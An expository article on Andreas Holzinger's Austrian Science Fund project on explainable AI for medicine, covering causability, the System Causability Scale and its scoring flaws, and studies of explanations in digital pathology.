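# Andreas Holzinger's Austrian Science Fund project on a reference model of explainable AI for medicine

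## What the project set out to do

"A Reference Model of Explainable AI for the Medical Domain" was a computer science research project led by Andreas Holzinger that ran from November 2019 to July 2025. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the country's main public funder of basic research, paid for it as project P 32554. Explainable AI develops methods to show people why a machine-learning system gave a particular result. Holzinger wanted medical professionals to be able to retrace how a system reached its result, and wanted criteria for telling a good explanation from a poor one.

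### Black boxes in medicine

A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. Most recent successes have come from neural networks, which consist of layers of connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer, to bring its output closer to the correct one. An engineer can write down every equation in the finished network and still be unable to tell a doctor why it classed one tissue sample as cancerous and the next as healthy. Such a model is called a black box because people cannot follow how it gets from input to result.

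A doctor most needs to see how a system reached its result when she disagrees with it. Suppose the system reports cancer in a sample that she judged to be healthy. A black box gives her no grounds for choosing between its result and her own judgment. If she can see what the result is based on, she may change her mind because it is a small group of cells she had overlooked, or she can discard the result because it is a smear of ink on the slide.

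Post-hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and explains a result after the system has given it. LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a common example. Suppose a network has classified a medical report as "urgent". The network represents the report as a vector *x* of numbers that people cannot interpret, so LIME also represents it as a readable vector *x′*, such as a list of the words it contains. LIME then produces variants of the report with some words missing, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model *g*(*x′*), such as a weighted sum over the words, that agrees with the network on variants close to the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation, which holds only for this report and others very similar to it.

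Ante-hoc explanation means building a model that people can read from the start. A decision tree for judging a patient's risk might begin with whether the patient is over 65, move on to blood pressure, and assign a risk class after a few more questions. The path through the questions is the explanation, so no other method is needed to reconstruct it.

### The argument of 2017

The project grew out of *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017), a paper that Holzinger, then at the Medical University of Graz, wrote with Chris Biemann, Constantinos Pattichis and Douglas Kell. Some of its sentences recur almost word for word in the grant's abstract. They argued that medicine is a special case because its professionals work with scattered data of very different kinds. They concentrated on images, text and "omics" data, which are large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and other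 molecules. An explanation in medicine therefore has to show how several kinds of data contributed to one result.

Holzinger and his colleagues made the modest central demand that doctors be able to retrace a system's decision when they need to, where the system complements them and in some cases even overrules them. They gave European data protection law as a large part of their motive, but read it neither as a ban on automatic learning nor as a duty to explain everything all the time. They also conceded that human experts are often unable, and sometimes unwilling, to explain their own decisions. That concession would weaken a demand for complete explanations from machines much more than it weakens a demand for explanations when somebody needs one.

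Holzinger and colleagues saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, since the best-performing methods are often the least transparent. One of their own examples counts against treating this as a law. Rich Caruana and colleagues had in 2015 applied additive models to medical records. An additive model computes a patient's risk as a sum of separate terms,

*f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …,

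with one curve for each attribute, such as age, and some further terms for pairs of attributes. A doctor can inspect each term by itself. These models coped with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of attributes, and their accuracy was comparable to that of the best unreadable methods. The result does not carry over easily to images, though, because a single pixel, unlike a patient's age, means nothing on its own.

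How hard images are can be seen from a technique that the paper describes at some length, activation maximization. The aim is to find out what a network has learned about a class ω, say "tumour", by searching for the input that excites the network most. The search maximizes

log *p*(ω | *x*) − λ‖*x*‖²,

where the first term is the network's confidence that the image *x* belongs to the class, and the second is a penalty that keeps pixel values small. The resulting pictures are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. Researchers can get more natural pictures if they replace the penalty with log *p*(*x*), a measure of how much *x* resembles real images. But if the model behind that measure fits its data too closely, the pictures can hide the network's faults. An explanation can thus become easier on the eye and less informative at the same time, which is a good reason to want some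 measure of quality other than a user's first impression.

The authors thought that no existing method was a complete solution. They hoped for progress from combining neural networks with explicit medical knowledge, from models that learn causes, and from systems with a human in the loop, who can question or correct the system as it works. They also mentioned stochastic grammars, which are sets of rules with probabilities attached, as a way to learn structures that people can interpret. Grammars also appear in the project's final report, but in a different role.

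### The grant and the move to Vienna

The FWF awarded the project €392,774 under its programme for projects with a single principal investigator. The project ran from 4 November 2019 to 3 July 2025. It was planned to last four years, according to *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an interview with Holzinger in the FWF's online magazine, scilog, so it overran by about twenty months. The extra time seems to have brought no extra money, since the interview gives the same sum, rounded to €393,000, for the original four years.

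Holzinger changed universities during the project. When it started, he headed the Human-Centered AI Lab at the Medical University of Graz, and until February 2022 he was also a visiting professor in Alberta, Canada. According to his TU Graz profile, he became a full professor at the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna (BOKU) on 1 March 2022. His new subject was the digital transformation of farm and forest operations. The chair is in an institute of forest engineering, and the province of Lower Austria supports it as an endowed professorship, according to BOKU's *Einladung Antrittsvorlesung Holzinger 2022* (2022).

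The FWF now names BOKU as the only research institution, which implies that the grant moved with Holzinger. The project kept a link to Graz through Bastian Pfeifer of the Medical University there, who was its national collaboration partner. Holzinger is also still the principal investigator of a team in that university's *Research focus on Human-Computer-Interaction for Medicine and Healthcare*. From 2022, however, the project on medical explanation was formally based among forestry researchers, and its publications reflect that.

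### Two statements of aims

The FWF publishes two short texts about the project, the abstract from its beginning and a summary of the final report. Both describe the same general purpose, but they differ on what the project was supposed to deliver.

| | Opening abstract | Final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make existing algorithms transparent and retraceable for a medical professional, on demand | To develop transparent and trustworthy methods that let people retrace machine decisions |
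| Means | Machine learning together with a continuous stream of sensor data and the implicit knowledge of human experts | A library of explanatory patterns and a formal grammar for combining them |
| Quality of explanations | No measure | Criteria and benchmarks for a good explanation, and principles for measuring how effective explanations are |
| Link to the user | Use of human cognitive abilities | A mapping from human understanding to machine explanations |
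| Open results | All algorithms and tools | A framework with benchmarks and datasets |

The final summary no longer mentions the sensor data or the implicit knowledge, which is what experts know but can't put into words. It adds the library and the grammar, which are the most concrete items in either text, and a reader could check whether they exist. The summary doesn't show whether they do, because it is in the present tense throughout and describes what the project "aims" to do, even though the project was over by then.

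The term "reference model" appears in the grant's title but in neither text. In computing, a reference model is an abstract description of the parts of a kind of system and how they relate, which different builders can share. The best-known example is the OSI model of computer networks, which divides communication into seven layers. The lowest carries signals over a cable or by radio, the middle ones address and deliver the data, and the highest serves programs such as e-mail. Each layer offers fixed services to the one above, so a company that makes network cards and one that writes e-mail software can work without consulting each other.

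A reference model for medical explanation would also need parts and relations. The parts would include the patient's data, the model that makes the prediction, the method that explains it, and the explanation interface, through which the user receives and questions explanations. The user is also part of the reference model, with particular training and a particular task. The relations would state what each part must pass on to the next. For example, they would state what an explanation method must supply so that a pathologist can ask how the result would change if a value were different. The reference model would also need some test of whether the final explanation is good.

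On this reading, the final summary describes a reference model without using the name. An explanatory pattern might be "this region counted towards the result" or "a lower value would have changed the result". A library of such patterns would supply the parts, a grammar would set out how to combine them, and the criteria and benchmarks would serve as the test. The idea also appears elsewhere in the field. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) count reference modelling among the main contributions that ontologies (formal accounts of a field's concepts and their relations) can make to explainable AI.

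### Reading the list of publications

The project's recorded output is large for a grant of this size. The FWF lists 99 publications with 4,847 citations, five "datasets and models", three outreach events and eleven awards, a category that also includes keynote lectures and editorships. The totals are still changing, and the German edition of the FWF's record lists 101 publications and 5,136 citations. The two additional publications are papers from 2025.

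Three of the 99 entries are preprints of papers also listed in published form, which leaves 96 separate works. The citation total shows how much attention the papers received together, but not whether a particular promised result exists. Of the five "datasets and models", the FWF classes four as computer models or algorithms and one, the test images named Kandinsky Patterns, as a data analysis technique. It classes none as a dataset, although Holzinger refers to datasets in his final summary. The difference may only be in the labels, since a collection of test images can serve as a dataset.

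Some of the project's publications are also credited to FeatureCloud, an EU project on federated learning, in which hospitals train a common model without pooling their patients' data. Holzinger's team in Graz worked on explanation within FeatureCloud from 2019 to 2024. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists FeatureCloud's publications under *Privacy preserving federated machine learning and blockchaining for reduced cyber risks*. Sixteen of them are also on the FWF's list, about one in six of the Austrian total. One is a toolbox of personas, invented but typical users who help designers to plan AI systems. Another, which pictures pathologists' decisions as a roadbook, goes back to a conference in July 2019, four months before the FWF's funding began. The 2019 paper that introduced causability, the project's central notion of how much causal understanding an explanation gives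 its user, is only on the EU list.

Another Austrian grant had very similar aims. From July 2020 to June 2023, the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) financed *EMPAIA*, a pathology project with the Medical University of Graz as partner. It was also meant to make machine decisions retraceable for medical experts and to measure causability. Researchers commonly and legitimately credit one paper to several grants, so adding up the funders' lists would count some papers twice, and nobody can say with confidence what the €392,774 alone paid for.

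Eleven of the listed publications deal with forestry, farming or crops, all from 2022 or later. Some apply the project's ideas to these fields. In *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI*, Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022) adapted the human in the loop into a "farmer-in-the-loop" and a "forester-in-the-loop", and included explanation and verification in one of three research areas for the following seven years. In *From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0*, Holzinger and colleagues (2024) wanted AI to add to foresters' skills rather than replace them. A paper on simulating cable corridors, the lanes along which foresters haul timber by cable, is much less closely related to a doctor's question about a diagnosis.

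Holzinger addressed this in the interview with scilog, before most of these papers appeared, by stressing that the project was basic research. He said medicine and biology were important areas of application, but the results also applied to "agriculture and forestry, climate research or even zoology", and he called the work generic. This is persuasive for methods, because a technique that finds the inputs behind a network's result works in much the same way whether the inputs describe proteins or trees. The FWF also assigned the project wholly to computer science.

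It is less persuasive for the reference model. In the same interview, Holzinger said that no explanation can suit everyone, and that explanations must adapt to what their users already know. If he is right, researchers have to find out from pathologists what they need from an explanation, because the papers on forestry cannot provide that information.

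## Causability and how to measure it

To find out whether an explanation suits a pathologist, researchers need to measure its quality. Holzinger proposes causability, a term from *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, which he published with Langs and colleagues in April 2019, seven months before the Austrian grant began. A questionnaire for measuring causability followed in the grant's first months.

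### Explainability and causability

Holzinger and colleagues use "explainability" in a technical sense, to mean highlighting the parts of a system's representations and of its model that contributed either to the model's accuracy in training or to a particular prediction. The term does not refer to a person's understanding of the subject. For example, a heat map that colours the pixels behind a network's result provides explainability in this sense whether or not a doctor looks at it.

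Causability is the extent to which explaining a statement, such as a diagnosis, gives a human expert a level of causal understanding set in advance for a particular context, and does so effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction. Holzinger and his colleagues call an explanation effective if it describes the statement in adequate detail, efficient if it takes little time and effort, and satisfactory if it serves the user's decision. Their account of effectiveness is weaker than the definition, since an adequately detailed explanation can still leave its reader without causal understanding.

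The definition of causability follows the usual definition of usability, the extent to which people can reach their goals with a product effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Causability replaces those goals with causal understanding. A program that delivers a diagnosis in two clicks is usable, but its causability is low if the doctor has no idea where the diagnosis came from. Causality, by contrast, is a relation between causes and effects in the world, such as smoking and damaged arteries, and it exists whether or not anybody understands it.

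To grade causal understanding, Holzinger and colleagues borrowed three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the level of association, *P*(*y* | *x*), a pathologist knows what a feature on a slide suggests about a disease. Intervention, *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*), concerns what would happen if someone brought *x* about rather than observed it, for example whether a treatment would cure a patient with characteristics *z*. The counterfactual level, *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), concerns whether *y* would have followed from *x* in a case where *x*′ and *y*′ occurred, for example whether it was the treatment that cured this patient. The group wanted to measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction at each level, which would make nine measures.

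### A property of a person?

The paper's definition makes causability a relation between an explanation, a user and a context. The same doctor can get a great deal of causal understanding from one explanation and none from another, and an explanation that works for a senior pathologist can fail with a student. This does not fit the abstract, which calls causability a property of a person and explainability a property of a system. If causability belonged to a person, a hospital could test each doctor once and use the result for every system she works with. The paper also describes causability as a measure of how usable the interface between human and AI is.

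The remark about persons makes more sense as advice on where to measure. An engineer can compute a heat map alone, but has to involve users to learn whether it helped them. On the relational reading, a causability score means little without knowing who gave it and for what task. The user in the definition also changed, from a human expert in 2019 to any user in 2020.

### Statements, models and ground truth

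Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, set the notion in a formal account. A statement *s*, whether a human or a machine makes it, is a function

*s* = *f*(*r*, *k*, *c*).

Suppose the unknown fact is whether a tissue sample contains cancer. Then *r* stands for representations of that fact, such as a scan of the slide. Existing knowledge, *k*, is whatever the algorithm contains for the machine, and includes implicit knowledge for the doctor. The context, *c*, is the technical runtime environment for the machine and the physical surroundings for the doctor.

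The authors never specify *f*, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula. It is more useful as a list of possible reasons for a disagreement between a doctor and a system. If the doctor has read the patient's file and the system has only the slide, they differ in *r*, and training the system on more slides will not remove that difference.

Both statements refer to the ground truth, the correct answer, which the machine represents in a model *m*ₘ and the human in a model *m*ₕ. Ideally the two models agree and both statements match the ground truth. Holzinger and colleagues see two obstacles to this. The first is that medical diagnoses often have no well-defined ground truth, a problem that artificial test images such as Holzinger's Kandinsky Patterns avoid. The second is that human models tend to rest on causal mechanisms, whereas the successful machine models rest on correlation or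 similarity.

They want an explanation to agree with both the statement and the model, which in turn should be based on the ground truth. When the statement is wrong, an explanation can accurately describe the model without giving the doctor any information about the disease, for example by pointing to a smear of ink.

### Does causability need a causal model?

From this account the authors argue that somebody has to connect the machine's model with a human one before anyone can measure the causability of a machine's explanation:

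1. Causability concerns a user's causal understanding, so it refers to a model that people can understand.
2. A human's explanation refers to such a model by definition.
3. A machine's explanation does so only if the machine's model is causal, or if someone defines a mapping between that model and a human one.
4. Most machine-learning models are not causal.
5. For most machine learning, therefore, someone has to define the mapping.

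(The published text has *m*ₕ, the human model, where the authors must mean *m*ₘ, since they go on to mention machine-learning algorithms.)

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "causal" can refer to two things here. A doctor may want to know what caused the model's output or what caused the patient's disease. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) mentions networks that had learned to detect a metal token which technicians use when they take X-rays. The token influenced the output but had nothing to do with the disease. An engineer can show that influence by erasing the token from an image and running the network again. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it works even on a model that has learned only correlations.

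Every program is a causal process that people can experiment on, so for questions about the output, it does not matter that most learned models are not causal models of the world. The user still needs the pixels translated into something she recognizes, such as "metal token", but she does not need them mapped onto a theory of the disease.

The lack of a causal model matters a great deal for questions about the disease, and a mapping would not make up for it. The Framingham risk tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease, gives a lower estimate when HDL cholesterol is higher, but drugs that raise HDL cholesterol have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials. A doctor can see from a mapping that HDL cholesterol is one of the inputs, but she has to learn from trials, or from a separately built causal model, whether raising it helps. The survey *Explainable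 AI for clinical and remote health applications* adds that interventions may change the distribution of a model's inputs so much that its results become unreliable.

Chou and colleagues concluded from a systematic review that current general-purpose algorithms for generating counterfactuals are not based on a causal theory and therefore cannot promote causability. This is right for explanations of a disease but too strong for explanations of a model's output. In one of their examples, a refused applicant learns that an income above $15,000 would have secured the loan. The bank bases its decision on the model's output, so a true account of that output is most of what the applicant needs. Medicine is harder because a patient's illness does not depend on the model's output.

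### The System Causability Scale

The questionnaire in the 2020 paper asks users what they think of the explanations, so it requires no mapping. It imitates the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation as a quick test of how usable people find a system. SUS users rate ten statements on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Favourable statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", alternate with unfavourable ones, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Each statement yields 0 to 4 points, with the unfavourable ones scored in reverse, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Research on many systems puts the average at about 68.

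The System Causability Scale (SCS) also has ten statements and five response options. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) offer it as a quick check on whether an explanation, an explanation interface or a whole explanation process suits its purpose. The preprint of their paper, *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, lists the Austrian grant as one of its funding sources, so the scale counts among the project's results.

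As an example, a physician from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham tool, which uses sex, age, total and HDL cholesterol, smoking, systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. The statements in the table are shortened, and the ratings run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| | Statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data covered all known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
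| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no support to understand them | 5 |
| 5 | They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6 | I could use them with what I already know | 3 |
| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
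| 10 | They arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings sum to 43. The authors divide by 50, the highest possible sum, and get 43/50 = 0.86.

The score ranges from 0.2 to 1, because a user who strongly disagrees with everything still contributes ten points. Ten neutral answers give 30/50 = 0.6. Subtracting 10 from the sum and dividing by 40 would make the scale start at zero and change the physician's result to 33/40 = 0.825.

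In the published ratings, the labels for statements 4 and 9 are "Need teacher/support" and "Needs references", the opposite of what the statements mean. The labels are probably shorthand, but if the physician answered the statements as labelled, reversing those two ratings would lower the sum to 37 and the score to 0.74.

### What a score leaves open

One physician's ratings of one tool cannot show that a scale is reliable. The Framingham tool is also a strange test for a scale meant for opaque systems, because it combines a few familiar risk factors in a published calculation. A doctor who rates it highly may already understand it from her medical training. The authors said they were already working on an evaluation study in medicine.

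All ten statements in the SCS are favourable, whereas the SUS, the model for the SCS, mixes favourable and unfavourable ones. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" ten times gives a system the maximum score of 1.0 on the SCS, but 50 out of 100 on the SUS, because the favourable and unfavourable statements cancel out.

Holzinger and colleagues concede that the ratings are ordinal. The five responses have an order, but nobody knows whether the distances between them are equal, and adding the ratings assumes that they are. For example, an explanation rated 2 and 5 on two statements scores 7, while one rated 3 and 3 scores 6. If users feel that "disagree" is much more than one point below "neutral", and should count as 0 instead of 2, the first explanation scores 5 and ranks below the second.

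The sum also obscures causability, the property the scale is named after. Only statement 5 concerns whether the explanations helped the user to understand causality, and it does not distinguish between Pearl's levels. A user who strongly disagrees with it and strongly agrees with the other nine statements produces a score of 0.92. Later researchers found by factor analysis that the ten statements of the SUS measure two things, usability and ease of learning. The 2020 paper contains no such analysis of the SCS, whose statements range from the completeness of the data to the speed of delivery. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, from 2025, recommends that clinicians rate attributes such as relevance and coherence separately, and treats a total as only an overall impression.

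The most serious objection to the scale is that it records how well users feel they understand. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, point out that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a system when tests show they don't. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people let a stranger use a copying machine first after hearing a reason that explained nothing. A researcher can test understanding by asking users to predict the system's next result or say where it will go wrong. The definition of causability seems to call for a test like this, because it requires that an explanation actually achieve causal understanding.

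### How others have used the scale

Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, applied the SCS to their own web tool, which predicts whether early tongue cancer will return. They invited 16 people, and 11 replied: five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. The average score was 0.74. The team took the scale to run from 0 to 1 and strongly recommended retraining the model and rebuilding the tool if the score fell below 0.5. Neutral answers give 0.6, so a tool would score below 0.5 only if its users on average leaned towards disagreement.

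Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran a more revealing test in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their networks first predict concepts that people can name, such as "plaque" or "scale" on a patch of skin, and then use those concepts to derive the result. Some users could also change a concept and see how the result changed. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images with such a network and rated it 0.68. Their average answer to the statement about causality was exactly neutral.

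In a parallel study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a network that suggested moves. Some saw its suggestions without any explanation, and those of them who had the accurate version of the network still scored its explanations at 0.74. Players who also saw the concepts gave 0.78, only two points more out of 50. Yet the players with concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for those without. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and each player saw only one version. Still, players gave 0.74 to explanations they never saw, so the scale probably reflects general contentment with the system.

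Furby and colleagues treated 0.68 as an average SCS score, but that is the average for the SUS. Because SCS scores run from 0.2 to 1, the equivalent score would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68, or about 0.74. Even this conversion assumes that the two scales behave alike, which nobody has shown.

For an Italian version, Attanasio and Mortezapour (*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, 2025) asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. They dropped statement 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, because only about half of the experts considered it necessary, and they divide the sum by 45. Five students then talked through their answers to show that the wording was clear. Attanasio and Mortezapour acknowledge that reliability over time remains untested.

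The scale has also been used well outside medicine. *APOLLO* (2024) used it to rate explanations in warnings about fraudulent e-mails, and *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* added five questions for detecting faked videos. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* used the answers as prompts for detailed interviews with domain experts. This may be the best use of the scale, because interviewers can follow up a low rating by asking what was missing, and they do not need a total score.

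### Rival measures and the position in 2026

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, class the SCS as a measure of user satisfaction, one of five things they think developers should measure. The others are the goodness of the explanation and the user's mental model of the system, performance, and reliance on the system. They also propose a seven-level scorecard for how deeply an explanation supports a user trying to make sense of a system. A heat map is at level 1, since it shows only what the system looked at. Examples of successes bring a system to level 2 and examples of failures to level 3, and higher levels require an account of its reasoning and of why it fails. A heat map with enthusiastic users could score 1.0 on the SCS and still be at level 1. But the scorecard grades what a system offers, so it cannot show that anybody understood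 it.

Performance is the measure closest to what a hospital wants to know. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians first diagnosed patients using a standard clinical score, then received AI predictions with one of three randomly assigned kinds of explanation. Their accuracy improved, but every group received both a prediction and an explanation, so the improvement may have come from the predictions alone.

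Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups and found that the field still has no standard protocol. They distinguish faithfulness (whether an explanation is true to the model) from plausibility (whether it convinces people). An explanation can have one without the other, and a user questionnaire can measure only plausibility.

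Faithfulness needs its own check, as an example from November 2026 shows. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated explanations for 50 intensive-care cases so that the researchers could validate a computed explainability score. The program that generated the explanations multiplied each raw value by a weight without first subtracting the average, so it listed sodium as raising almost every patient's risk, whatever their sodium level.

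*EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) does check the two separately. Its system explains predictions from long patient records. A program verifies that every passage the system quotes occurs in the record, and clinical reviewers judge in a pilot study how useful the explanations are. Many evaluations remain much simpler. In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (2026), two eye specialists, who had also supplied the correct diagnoses, gave 20 AI-written reports an average of 4.8 out of 5.

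Holzinger has meanwhile gone back to mixing favourable and unfavourable statements. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, presents ten statements in five opposed pairs, with which users rate how reliable a language model's answers seem. In a trial, 193 people made 386 evaluations. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related statements and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87. Müller and colleagues state that they have not compared the scores with any objective measure of error. They also write that their study validated the scale in the same sense as the original SCS paper validated its own, although that paper had ratings from only one physician.

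## Explaining diagnoses in digital pathology

Holzinger's group chose pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, to test its ideas about explanation. Pathology laboratories are replacing the microscope with digital scans of complete slides, called whole slide images, which provide a lot of data for machine learning. A scan can produce up to 2.7 gigabytes per square centimetre before compression, so networks usually work on small patches and then combine the results. Pathology was also a practical choice, because three of the five people who wrote the 2019 paper on causability worked at the Institute of Pathology in Graz.

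Pathologists can also explain a decision by pointing to the lesions, cells or differences in staining behind it, as Border and Sarder (2022) note in *From What to Why, the Growing Need for a Focus Shift*. Border and Sarder call this the "gold standard" for an explainable system. Researchers can therefore compare a machine's explanation with a human one for the same image.

### A liver biopsy explained twice

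The 2019 paper gives an example from a human pathologist, who diagnosed steatohepatitis (a fatty, inflamed liver) with mild scarring. The tissue looked as if alcohol had caused the damage, but the pathologist ended the diagnosis by asking whether the patient had a history of alcohol abuse.

Holzinger and colleagues asked the pathologist what had been relevant on the slides, and he listed a dozen findings. Fatty change took up about 30% of the liver tissue. Cells near the centres of the lobules, the liver's small working units, had swollen and contained clumps of protein, and white blood cells surrounded most of them. Several findings were normal. For example, the lobules had kept their structure, and the liver cells still lay in plates one cell thick. There is no obvious way to show such findings on a heat map, because no particular pixels indicate that cirrhosis is absent.

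The pathologist also described how to read any liver biopsy. He would first check the number and size of the samples and the quality of the stain. At low magnification he would check the structure of the lobules and count the portal fields, which contain blood vessels and bile ducts. Ideally there should be 10 to 15 portal fields. At higher magnification he would go through a long checklist of vessels, ducts, cells and scars, with several possible values for each.

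The paper calls the list of findings a post-hoc explanation and the general procedure an ante-hoc one. The second label is generous, because the pathologist's checklist lists only where to look and lacks the rule that a decision tree uses to turn answers into a result. Holzinger and colleagues write that the features contribute with different weights and through causal relations that an expert has learned from training and experience, but neither explanation gives those weights. Even the gold standard therefore leaves out how the findings lead to the diagnosis.

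Experienced pathologists may not take that step consciously. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* draws on interviews with 25 pathologists, one of whom wondered whether the profession was itself a black box. Senior colleagues can look at a slide and say it has a certain sort of picture, while juniors work through the layers and cell types in order. If so, a senior pathologist's list of findings is partly reconstructed after the diagnosis.

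### Recording pathologists at work

Researchers might learn more by watching experts than by asking them. According to its opening abstract, the project would use experts' implicit knowledge, and the 2019 paper proposed observing pathologists during diagnosis to map the relevant areas. The maps were meant to help explain a network through features pathologists already know.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of How a Pathologist Makes a Diagnosis* (2020), Pohn, Kargl and colleagues developed a way to visualize the diagnostic process. In *Understanding and Explaining Diagnostic Paths* (2022), Markus Plass and colleagues observed pathologists at work and tracked their steps, including how long they spent on "hot spots" and which magnification they used for which finding. The team divided the process into building blocks.

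The group made the recordings it had planned, but still described training AI on the building blocks as future work. The recordings also don't directly capture implicit knowledge, since a pathologist may look at a spot for a long time because it decides the case or because it is blurred.

### Five ways to show an explanation

Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a review that Holzinger co-authored, describe five common ways of presenting an explanation. They illustrate them with Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. The laboratory stains the tissue for Ki-67, and the pathologist estimates the labelling index:

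labelling index = 100 × (stained tumour nuclei) / (all tumour nuclei).

A high index means the tumour is growing quickly. A program can calculate the index by finding every tumour nucleus and classifying it as positive or negative.

| Form | What the pathologist sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A heat map of the pixels that mattered for the classification | Shows where the network responded, but not to what; different techniques can give different maps |
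| Concept attribution | Scores for how much concepts such as colour or nuclear area mattered | Somebody must first define and label the concepts |
| Prototypes | Typical examples of positive and negative nuclei | The user has to work out what the examples have in common |
| Counterfactuals | Similar nuclei, changed just enough to alter the classification | The changes may be biologically unrealistic |
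| Trust scores | Marks on the nuclei about which the network is unsure | A network can be confident and wrong |

*Explainable AI*, a Masaryk University presentation on medical images, describes some of these drawbacks. Unlike the other four, trust scores give no reason for a result. They show a pathologist which nuclei to check, which may be more useful than a reason when a tissue slide contains thousands of nuclei.

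### The explainability paradox

Theodore Evans and colleagues tested these five forms on users in *The explainability paradox* (2022). Their questionnaire had 25 respondents: 12 consultants, six researchers, four pathologists in training and three technicians. The team also interviewed experts. The respondents saw sample results from a program that counts Ki-67-stained nuclei, along with seven explanations, because saliency maps and counterfactuals each came in two versions. For each explanation, they rated four statements, which covered whether it was intelligible, informative and valuable to them.

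The pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that matched their own way of reaching a diagnosis, according to *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also worried that simple explanations leave a lot of room for interpretation. An explanation that looks familiar is easy to accept and, for the same reason, easy to misread. Suppose a heat map highlights a brown nucleus. A pathologist who would have called the nucleus positive because of its stain will probably assume that the network did too, although it may have responded to the shape. Plass and colleagues cite the study in warning that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias.

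The study's materials limit what its ratings can show. Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a record of the study's public code, shows that the team produced the heat map with Grad-CAM, a standard method, but mocked up the counterfactual images with morphing software and made the remaining graphics in an image editor. This is a reasonable way to compare formats before building them, but the respondents were judging what such explanations might look like, and most of the examples could not show whether a working method would accurately represent the network. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) points out that Evans and colleagues also did not measure whether the explanations changed pathologists' trust or reliance in practice.

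Later evidence suggests that the worry was justified. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly of X-rays and other scans. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose, and two of them found an improvement. In one of the others, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong results. About 60% of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, often because they involved few clinicians, so the exact proportions are unreliable. But a rise in trust is not evidence that clinicians have become better at spotting errors.

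### Pathologists and programs on PD-L1

The Austrian grant partly funded *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (Plass, Olteanu and colleagues, 2025), though Holzinger was not an author. The study examined PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide which lung cancer patients should receive immunotherapy. The tumour proportion score is the percentage of living tumour cells that stain for PD-L1, and the cutoffs for treatment are 1% and 50%.

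The team took samples from 51 consecutive patients diagnosed in Graz in 2020. Six pathologists, one of them still in training, scored the glass slides and then, at least a month later, the digital scans. Two commercial programs scored the same cases. Roche's uPath has European certification only for the 50% cutoff and needs a pathologist to outline the tumour. Visiopharm's program finds the tumour by itself but is sold only for research. For the digital scans, the table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

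| Score category | Six pathologists with one another | Visiopharm with the pathologists' median | Roche with the pathologists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.662 | 0.551 | 0.160 |
| Below 1% | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.183 |
| 1% to below 50% | 0.574 | 0.540 | 0.092 |
| 50% or more | 0.873 | 0.590 | 0.247 |
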